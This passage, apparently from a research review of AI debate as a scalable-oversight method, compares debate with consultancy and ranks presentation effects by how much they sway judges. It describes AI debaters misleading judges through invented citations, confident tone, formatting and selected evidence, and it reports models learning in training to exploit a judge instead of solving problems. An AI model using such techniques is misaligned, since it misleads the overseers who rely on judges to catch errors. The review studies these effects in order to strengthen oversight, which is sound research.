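Khan and colleagues used stronger debaters and again found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. In their main experiment, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions and were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Debate led to higher accuracy both when judges only read a transcript and when they could ask questions. People who saw just the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, but they answered a separate set of 24 questions, which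 may have been easier or harder. The 28-point gain over unaided judges is therefore less certain than the 10-point gain over consultancy.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* had 68 people judge GPT-4o's arguments over claims about Covid. Half already held mainstream views and half were sceptical of them. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Final accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy by 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and by 4.7 points for the sceptics, though the difference for the sceptics was not statistically significant.

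Much of that gap came from lone consultants misleading judges. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge gave up the right answer about half the time.

The newest human experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror-image molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each participant judged one session. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = .028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

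The 16-point rise probably overstates the benefit, because the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing. Two other groups read debates before discussing them with others. Reading the debate raised one group's accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0% and the other's from 50.5% to 54.3%, though neither rise was significant after correction for multiple tests. Weighted by size, the three groups rose from about 48% to about 59%, so ten points is a better estimate than 16.

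| Experiment | Who argued | Who judged | Judge alone, or before the session | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | A model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
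| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | GPT-4o | People | 61.4% before consultancy, 63.2% before debate | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Claude Opus 4.5 | People | 51.3% before consultancy, 41.3% before debate | 48.8% | 57.6% |

### Debate adds little when the judge already has the facts

Khan and colleagues' model judges had the most to gain, because they couldn't see the story and, without debate, scored at chance. A model that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between chance and that score.

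*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest test with model judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued on nine sets of questions, and four models judged, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy throughout. On questions about an article that only the debaters could read, debate also made every judge except Gemma 7B more accurate than it was when answering alone.

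On questions in subjects such as maths, logic and science, where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not reliably make judges more accurate than they were alone. It helped GPT-3.5 (p = .037), made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and lowered the accuracy of Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the judge could read the article, it did better than under any protocol.

Kenton and colleagues regard consultancy as a weak baseline, since the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. They therefore also compared the two methods using only cases where the consultant, or one of the two debaters, defended the answer it would have chosen itself. Overall, judges were then more accurate with consultancy than with debate on the hidden-article questions, and about equally accurate on the others. Debate was still much better when the chosen answer was wrong, which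 matters most for catching a mistaken AI.

The 2026 experiment found mixed results for newer model judges, which had no hidden information to gain from the debates. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = .068), and did not significantly change that of GPT-4o or two Gemini models. The accuracy of the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. These models had probably seen the facts in training, so they had little to learn from the debaters.

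### Gains and presentation effects on one scale

These experiments started from very different levels of accuracy, so the table below converts their results to log-odds. An accuracy of 84% is 1.66 in log-odds and 74% is 1.05, so debate's advantage in Michael and colleagues' experiment is 0.61.

For presentation effects, the table shows how far each feature pushes judges towards the side that has it. The figures for the four manipulations are Liu and colleagues' regression coefficients. The other log-odds are the author's calculations from published percentages, with ties split evenly where judges could call them.

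| Comparison | Judge | Measured result | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Accuracy gains** | | | |
| Debate over consultancy, human debaters (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% against 74% | 0.61 |
| Debate over consultancy, AI debaters (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% against 78% | 0.73 |
| Debate over consultancy, Covid claims (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*) | People | 70.1% against 60.0% | 0.45 |
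| Debate over consultancy, little-known science (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*) | People | 57.6% against 48.8% | 0.36 |
| Debate over judging alone (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% against 60% | 1.59 |
| Debate over consultancy (Khan and colleagues) | A model | 76% against 54% | 0.99 |
| Debate over judging alone (Khan and colleagues) | A model | 76% against 48% | 1.23 |
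| **Presentation effects** | | | |
| Four manipulations pooled (Liu and colleagues) | People | 8.6 points | 0.37 |
| Verbosity, anchoring, jargon, fallacies (Liu and colleagues) | People | 11.1, 9.2, 7.2, 7.1 points | 0.48, 0.39, 0.30, 0.30 |
| Speaking first, though the stories also differed (Liu and colleagues) | People | 63% against 41% | 0.43 |
| Expert label over unknown source (Marioriyad and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 9 points | 0.36 |
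| Confident paper over hedged one (Macharla Vasu and colleagues) | Six models | 4.5 to 21.5 points | 0.18 to 0.92 |
| Native-like over non-native-like English (Macharla Vasu and colleagues) | Six models | −1 to 2.5 points | −0.04 to 0.10 |
| Longer answer with no new facts (Soumik) | Five models | Bias score −0.12 to 0.44 | −0.24 to 0.94 |
| Markdown over plain prose (Soumik) | Five models | Bias score 0.10 to 0.76 | 0.20 to 1.99 |
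| Invented citations on the wrong answer (Yin and colleagues) | Three models | About 20 to 42 points | 1.6 to 3.3 |

The pooled push on human judges is half as large as debate's advantage over consultancy in Khan and colleagues' experiment, three-fifths as large in Michael and colleagues', and about as large in the 2026 experiment. It is less than a quarter of debate's gain over judging alone in Khan and colleagues' experiment. In debates that judges get right 84% of the time, a push of 0.37 would move verdicts by about five percentage points, half the accuracy gap between debate and consultancy.

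These ratios are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the pooled push runs from 0.13 to 0.60. If we treat every verdict as independent, the interval for debate's advantage runs from about 0 to 1.2 in Michael and colleagues' experiment and from 0.4 to 1.1 in Khan and colleagues'. With Khan and colleagues' tighter interval, the push could be anything from a fifth of the advantage to slightly more than all of it. The real uncertainty is larger, because Khan and colleagues used only 47 questions and Liu and colleagues only four stories.

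The largest effects on model judges, from markdown and invented citations, exceed the entire gain from debate in Khan and colleagues' experiment. But the judges shown the markdown and citations heard no objections, and the baseline for the citation figures came from a different test. In the most recent results, the effects of confident wording are mostly below 0.99, which is the advantage of debate over consultancy for a model judge.

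### Moving verdicts without lowering accuracy

A push costs accuracy mainly when it favours the wrong side, and Liu and colleagues manipulated each side equally often.

Kenton and colleagues found that verdicts can shift without a change in accuracy. Their judge models often favoured an answer because of its position, and did so more in debates than under the other protocols. But judging every question with the answers in both orders didn't significantly change average accuracy compared with a random order, because the bias had favoured correct and incorrect answers about equally.

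In their test of best-of-N selection, choosing the most persuasive of four arguments also seemed to raise a debater's Elo rating without making the judge significantly more accurate. A presentation effect of 0.37 therefore doesn't mean that 0.37 of debate's gain in accuracy is at risk in every experiment.

### Gains measured with some controls in place

Researchers limited some presentation effects when they measured debate's gains. Khan and colleagues used word limits and swapped orders, and they showed human judges the answers in random positions. Kenton and colleagues told debaters to stay within 150 words per turn. The 2026 experiment set a limit of 100 words and showed judges the arguments in both orders.

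The debate experiments controlled for both length and slot, so the effects of these two in the table can't simply be subtracted from the accuracy gains. The experiments did not control for tone, confidence or jargon, which a debater could use freely within the length limit.

The detective debates had no verified quotes, and their judges did little better than chance. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, 13 of the 16 judges who answered a questionnaire said they mostly relied on quotes. The effect of presentation may be smaller, even in log-odds, when judges can see a decisive passage than when the evidence leaves them guessing.

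Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that the field has no systematic way to compare methods of supervising stronger AI systems, and that experiments on debate don't generalize to other protocols. The results in the table are even harder to compare, because they come from settings as different as human judges of six-speech detective debates and models that graded single papers. The accuracy gains for model judges also come from 2024, while several of the presentation effects come from models two years newer.

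### Consultancy is exposed too

Subtracting the presentation effect from debate's advantage over consultancy would be a mistake, since consultants can also sway judges through presentation. Michael and colleagues tagged 8% of the wrong verdicts in consultancies as cases where rhetoric and style persuaded the judge, the same share as in debates.

In that experiment's human consultancies, judges were right 60% of the time when the consultant was lying. The reported average was 74%, so if honest and dishonest consultants were equally common, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with the honest ones. For a rough calculation, the worst case for accuracy is that everyone who argues for the wrong answer gets a push of 0.37 and nobody else does.

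| | Before the push | After the push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | 84% | 78.5% |
| Consultancy, honest consultant | 88% | 88% |
| Consultancy, dishonest consultant | 60% | 51% |
| Consultancy overall | 74% | 69.5% |
| Debate's advantage | 10 points | 9 points |

Debate loses 5.5 points of accuracy, but its advantage over consultancy shrinks by only one point because consultancy loses almost as much. This calculation assumes that style helps a consultant as much as it helps a debater. It might help the consultant more, because nobody is there to object, and debate's advantage would then grow.

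A judge who answers alone reads no arguments, so style can't sway them. Debate's advantage over that judge would shrink by the full 5.5 points. On questions where debate barely beats the judge alone, that could eliminate its benefit.

### How much accuracy is left to lose

The errors that remain in human debates limit how much harm presentation can have done. Michael and colleagues estimate that a judge who could read the story would be right about 92.5% of the time, since some questions are ambiguous or have faulty answers. Their debate judges scored 8.5 points lower. Bad style may explain some of this gap, but so may inattention, poorly chosen quotes and other mistakes.

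Khan and colleagues read all 161 wrong verdicts in their main experiment. In 67% of the wrongly judged debates, the correct side had chosen its evidence poorly, and in 26% it had failed to answer its opponent properly. Their list of causes doesn't include rhetoric, so they may have counted a few such cases under other causes. In consultancy, the most common problem, at 74%, was that the judge couldn't get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Debate's advantage over consultancy in this experiment probably came mostly from having an opponent who could produce that evidence.

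Combining the verdicts of several judges suggests a tighter limit on these effects. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six votes per question, weighted by each judge's confidence, debate accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. With 47 questions, 98% means about one wrong answer. If better presentation had drawn most judges to the same wrong answer, voting would not have corrected the error, so this can't have happened on many of these questions.

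The limit is weaker if judges read different debates on the same question. An unusually polished argument for the wrong answer would then fool only the judges who read it, and voting would hide the effect. Khan and colleagues could not tell whether voting had corrected for careless judges or averaged out differences between strong and weak debaters. Most training would collect only one verdict per question, so it would not have the protection of a vote.

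## Which effects would change debate outcomes if they were removed?

Removing a presentation feature would make judges more accurate only if the feature helps the wrong side more than the correct side. Most features probably help both sides about equally when one model writes for both. The most likely exceptions are invented evidence that nobody checks and the style of a critic who always attacks. Nobody appears to have removed just one feature from AI debates and measured accuracy again, so the answer rests on a simple calculation, one experiment that removed all the debaters' prose, and indirect evidence.

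### How much accuracy style can cost

The calculation is the author's own. Suppose the correct side would win with log-odds a if neither side had an advantage in style, and that such an advantage is worth b to the side that has it. The log-odds of a correct verdict are then

a − b if only the wrong side has the advantage

a + b if only the correct side has it

a if both sides have it or neither does.

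For a judge who starts undecided, Liu and colleagues' pooled shift of 8.6 points corresponds to b = 0.35, and the top of their interval, 14.2 points, corresponds to b = 0.58. The starting accuracies below, 76% for model judges and 88% for human judges, come from Khan and colleagues' debates. At 76%, the log-odds a is 1.15, so a style effect of b = 0.35 that helps the wrong side lowers it to 0.80, an accuracy of 69%.

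| Who has the advantage | 76%, b = 0.35 | 88%, b = 0.35 | 76%, b = 0.58 | 88%, b = 0.58 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the wrong side | 69.1% | 83.8% | 63.9% | 80.4% |
| Either side, equally often | 75.4% | 87.5% | 74.5% | 86.7% |
| Both sides at once | 76% | 88% | 76% | 88% |
| Always the correct side | 81.8% | 91.2% | 85.0% | 92.9% |

Style that helps each side equally often lowers a judge's accuracy by only about half a point at b = 0.35 and about a point and a half at b = 0.58. Accuracy falls because a judge who is usually right has slightly more correct verdicts to lose than wrong ones to fix.

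For the first column, the whole range of cases fits in one line. If c is the share of debates in which only the correct side has the advantage, and w the share in which only the wrong side has it, then

change in accuracy = 5.8c − 6.9w points.

If the style that judges favour appeared on the wrong side in 60% of cases and on the right side in 40%, accuracy would fall by 1.8 points. Accuracy therefore depends much more on how often the wrong side has that style than on how strongly judges respond to it.

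The detective debates are a real example of the even split, because Liu and colleagues gave each manipulation to the two sides equally often. The manipulations changed verdicts but barely changed accuracy. Judges were right in 37 of 72 verdicts on plain debates (51.4%) and 153 of 297 on manipulated ones (51.5%).

With an even split, at 76% accuracy and b = 0.35, removing the style would still change at least six verdicts in a hundred, some for the better and some for the worse. Training also responds to changes too small to reverse a verdict. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers sampled the judge eight times per debate and used the share of votes as the reward. The critic's quibbles about a problem's wording rarely won a majority but sometimes earned part of the reward.

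The calculation treats all debates as equally close, which probably overstates the damage. If the evidence were instead decisive in 52 of 100 debates and the judge guessed in the other 48, accuracy would again be 76%, but style that always helped the wrong side would lower it by 4.2 points instead of 6.9.

### Features that both sides can use

When the same model argues both answers under the same instructions, neither side is better able to use confident wording, bold type or polished English. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, both debaters had the same word limit and the same instructions to use persuasive rhetoric as well as logic and to leave out closing summaries, since more rounds would follow.

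Two debaters can have access to the same presentation techniques and still use them unequally. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when assigned the wrong answer. They reduced the problem by rewriting the prompts and by choosing the most tempting wrong answer for each question. When debaters tend to concede wrong answers, a confident tone is a sign of being right, so removing differences in confidence would lower the judge's accuracy. Training would probably end the concessions, because a debater that concedes loses. The judge would then have one fewer clue, but neither side would gain an unfair advantage.

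Confidence can also go with being wrong, as when a careful debater writes "probably" and a mistaken opponent never does. Nobody seems to have measured whether confidence more often goes with being right or wrong in debates. So although judge models respond strongly to confidence, it is hard to tell how removing its effect would change outcomes.

Both sides can use jargon, but the wrong side should gain more from it, because in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments it helped only explanations with a gap. Its effect on verdicts in the detective debates was small and uncertain, so removing it might raise accuracy by a percentage point or two.

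Invented citations are much more likely to favor the wrong side, because the correct side can usually cite something real, while the wrong side may have to make something up. The smallest of the three rough estimates of their effect from Yin and colleagues' tests was b = 1.6. An effect that large in favor of the wrong side would lower accuracy from 76% to 39%. If the wrong side invented a source in only one debate in five, accuracy would still fall by about seven points. The judges in those tests never heard an objection, so the loss in a real debate should be smaller.

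Labelling evidence as unverified is a weak substitute for removing it. Khan and colleagues report that their model judges sometimes believed quotes marked as unverified, despite an instruction to trust only verified ones.

Whether longer answers are more likely to be wrong seems to depend on the task. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), copies of a small model answered maths problems, read each other's reasoning and revised their answers, with no judge. Wrong answers were consistently longer than correct ones, and accuracy fell over the rounds. The researchers suspect that the long, mistaken reasoning dominated the shared discussion and misled the other copies. A judge that favoured longer answers would do badly here but very well on the original pairs of *JudgmentBench*, where the better output was almost always the longer one.

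A judge's existing beliefs help only the debater defending the answer the judge favours, whereas both debaters can write confidently. Irving and colleagues worried that a debater could open with a false statement the judge already believes, and that the opponent might be unable to change the judge's mind. Removing style would do little to reduce this advantage, because it comes from the claim itself.

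### What swaps, limits and fixed formats already remove

Averaging results over both orders cancels the advantage of a slot but not the advantage of having the last word. Word limits remove most of the advantage of longer arguments.

A limit can also cut useful work. Arcadia Alignment tested whether the gains from adding a critic and a reply came simply from generating more text. Its researchers gave a proposer without a critic a thinking budget as large as the longest full debate. Debate still produced more accurate solutions on programming problems and visual puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on formal proofs.

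Standardizing the format can also lower accuracy if the writer has to do it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a side experiment in which a proposer was trained without a critic to write numbered steps of limited length, meant to make its solutions easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell faster. The paper suggests that following the format may have taken effort away from the mathematics. A program that strips bold type and headings after the debater has finished writing would avoid this problem.

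The same team had the model in training write two solutions to a problem and rewarded whichever one the judge preferred. Although both solutions could use the same stylistic tricks, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. The judge was choosing on grounds other than correctness. A style that both sides use equally may therefore be harmless in a single comparison but harmful over a whole training run, because the model practises winning the judge's favour instead of doing the maths.

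### When training gives the advantage to one role

In a debate with assigned answers, the same model argues the correct side in half its debates and the wrong side in the other half, so a habit that wins debates appears on both sides. This may be why, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, judges became more accurate as debaters trained. Khan and colleagues also found that accuracy rose more steeply with best-of-N selection when the judge model itself chose the speeches than when a different model chose them. If selection had mostly found tricks that worked on this judge and helped the wrong side, using the same model for both roles should have lowered accuracy. But the other model, GPT-4-Base, had a very strong position bias, so it may just have chosen worse speeches.

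The proposer–critic format is different because the critic always gains by persuading the judge that the solution is wrong. Any stylistic advantage the critic has therefore helps the wrong side whenever the solution is right. If 75% of solutions are right, then w = 0.75 and c = 0.25, and an advantage of 0.35 lowers judge accuracy by 3.8 points. If 90% are right, it lowers accuracy by 5.7 points, so an emphatic critic reduces accuracy more as the proposer gets better.

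The critics in the training experiments did acquire such habits, including harsh language and misuse of the closing turn.

### What happened when debaters could only quote

Khan and colleagues came closest to removing presentation when they tested their model judge with quotes alone, arguments alone, and both together. In debates and consultancies alike, the judge did best with quotes alone and worst with arguments alone. They give the accuracies only in a chart, but describe the lead of quotes alone over quotes with arguments as large.

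The debaters' prose therefore helped the wrong side on balance, but the experiment removed much more than style. In the story of the pilot who turned back, a debater limited to quotes can show the judge that the pilot checked the gauge twice, or that his hands shook. Neither side can explain its quotes, answer the other side's, or add a claim the story doesn't support.

Allowing only quotes probably hurts the wrong side more, because it has to explain why its evidence points to a false answer, while the correct side's best quote may need no explanation. Quotes alone could therefore have won even if tone, confidence and polish had no effect on the judge. The researchers think arguments alone gave poor results because they made lying easier.

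The result also may not hold for questions that no single passage answers. Khan and colleagues judged that, among the debates people got wrong, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes in 26% and required large inferences beyond the text in 14%. Removing explanation from such debates could hurt the correct side. They kept the prose in their main experiments because people find it more natural to read, and they did not test the quotes-only version on human judges.

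### Why people picked the wrong side

The table lists the main causes Khan and colleagues found for their human judges' mistakes. A wrong verdict could have several causes, and the average is nearly two causes per debate.

| Cause | Share of wrong verdicts in debates |
| --- | --- |
| The correct side used its evidence poorly | 67% |
| The correct side did not answer its opponent properly | 26% |
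| The answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes | 26% |
| The judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 25% |
| The answer was only implicit in the story | 14% |
| The debate was confusing | 9% |
| The judge relied on a wrong intuition | 5% |
| The judge made an invalid leap of logic | 2% |

Often the correct side didn't quote a passage in the story that would have settled the question. In other debates it repeated an old quote instead of giving a new one. The published totals imply roughly 60 wrong verdicts in debates, so the 2% attributed to invalid logic is about one verdict. On this evidence, better quotes would fix far more mistakes than better-reasoning judges would.

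Style could still have contributed to many of these verdicts, since the list has no category for it. If a weak quote and a persuasive opponent together misled a judge, either quoting the decisive passage or removing the style might have led to the right verdict. The researchers did not report how often the correct side chose poor quotes in debates that judges got right, so the 67% doesn't show how much poor quotes raised the risk of a mistake.

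Judges' explanations are poor evidence of this kind of influence because judges seldom notice it. In the detective debates, Liu and colleagues could classify 194 explanations from people who had read a manipulated debate. Of these, 162 mentioned neither a bias nor a flaw in anyone's reasoning, and 64% of the people who wrote them had chosen the manipulated side. Of the 13 people who alluded to a bias, 8 (62%) had chosen that side.

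The calculation gives a rough upper limit on what the error review could have missed. Suppose judges were 88% accurate while style always helped the wrong side with b = 0.35. Without style they would have been 91% accurate, so style would have caused about a quarter of their mistakes. If style helped both sides equally often, removing it would raise accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

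### Debates with no words

Debates about images show how much a persuader can exploit a judge without any prose. Irving and colleagues' pixel experiment was the first of these, and a 2026 experiment was a more demanding version. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only 4 of the 36 cells in a picture. In consultancy, one agent gave a label for the picture and revealed the four cells that made the judge most confident in that label. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four cells to lower the judge's confidence. The agents could calculate their best moves against the judge.

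The experimenters first used a judge trained on randomly chosen cells. When they switched the consultant from random choices to the best possible ones, the judge named the true answer less often on all six sets of pictures, by 3.1 to 22.8 points. The consultant revealed only real cells, but it found combinations that the judge misread.

Debate mostly protected the judge from this exploitation. When both agents played as well as possible, accuracy ended between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above the level for random choices. But the opponent didn't add much insight, since debate never beat that level by more than 2.9 points at any strength, even though random choice amounts to averaging the judge's opinion over many sets of cells.

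Training the judge on the cells that agents chose removed the weakness as well. When the judge could also see the agent's answer, consultancy reached 94% accuracy on handwritten digits and debate reached between 88% and 94%. In another test, the agents could attach one of two symbols to each cell, a minimal form of argument. They mostly used the symbols to repeat the answer the judge already knew, and accuracy barely changed.

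The judge in this experiment was a classifier, which doesn't react to tone, and four cells are very different from a story. But the experiment suggests that debaters could still mislead through their choice of true evidence if all style were removed from a debate. Having an opponent, or a judge trained on selected evidence, would do more to reduce this problem than banning rhetoric.

### The effects in order

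This ranking assumes that debates have word limits and that the judge reads each debate in both orders where the format allows. Without word limits, length would rank first for model judges, because it let critics win almost every debate in training. The ranking depends mainly on whether an effect is associated with being wrong, so formatting ranks below jargon even though model judges react more strongly to formatting.

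| Rank | Effect | Likely result of removing it | Confidence and reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Invented citations and other unchecked evidence | A large gain in accuracy, perhaps several points even if only some debaters invent sources | Moderate. The wrong side has more need to invent, and current judge models believe the results, but no test let an opponent object. |
| 2 | A critic's last word and emphatic tone | Fewer correct solutions rejected, with a gain of roughly 4 to 6 points if the push is as large as in the detective debates | Moderate. Training gave these habits to the critic, but nobody has measured the size of the push separately. |
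| 3 | Differences in confidence | A change of a few points, up or down | Low on direction. The effect on model judges is well established, but confidence may go with being right or wrong. |
| 4 | Jargon | A gain of a point or two | Low. It should help weak explanations most, but its measured effect on verdicts could be zero. |
| 5 | Formatting | Many changed verdicts from some model judges, but little change in accuracy | Moderate. Both sides can format equally, unless training teaches only one role to do it. |
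| 6 | Differences in length within the word limit | Little change | Moderate. Speeches can still differ by a factor of two, but longer ones aren't consistently right or wrong. |
| 7 | Fluency | Almost no change | Fairly high for model judges, which barely reacted to it. Lower for people. |
| 8 | The slot an answer occupies | No change in average accuracy | High. Averaging the two orders already cancels it. |

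The first two effects would swap ranks in debates about a supplied text, where software can reject invented quotes. In debates with assigned answers, where either side may speak last, the second effect would matter only about as much as formatting.
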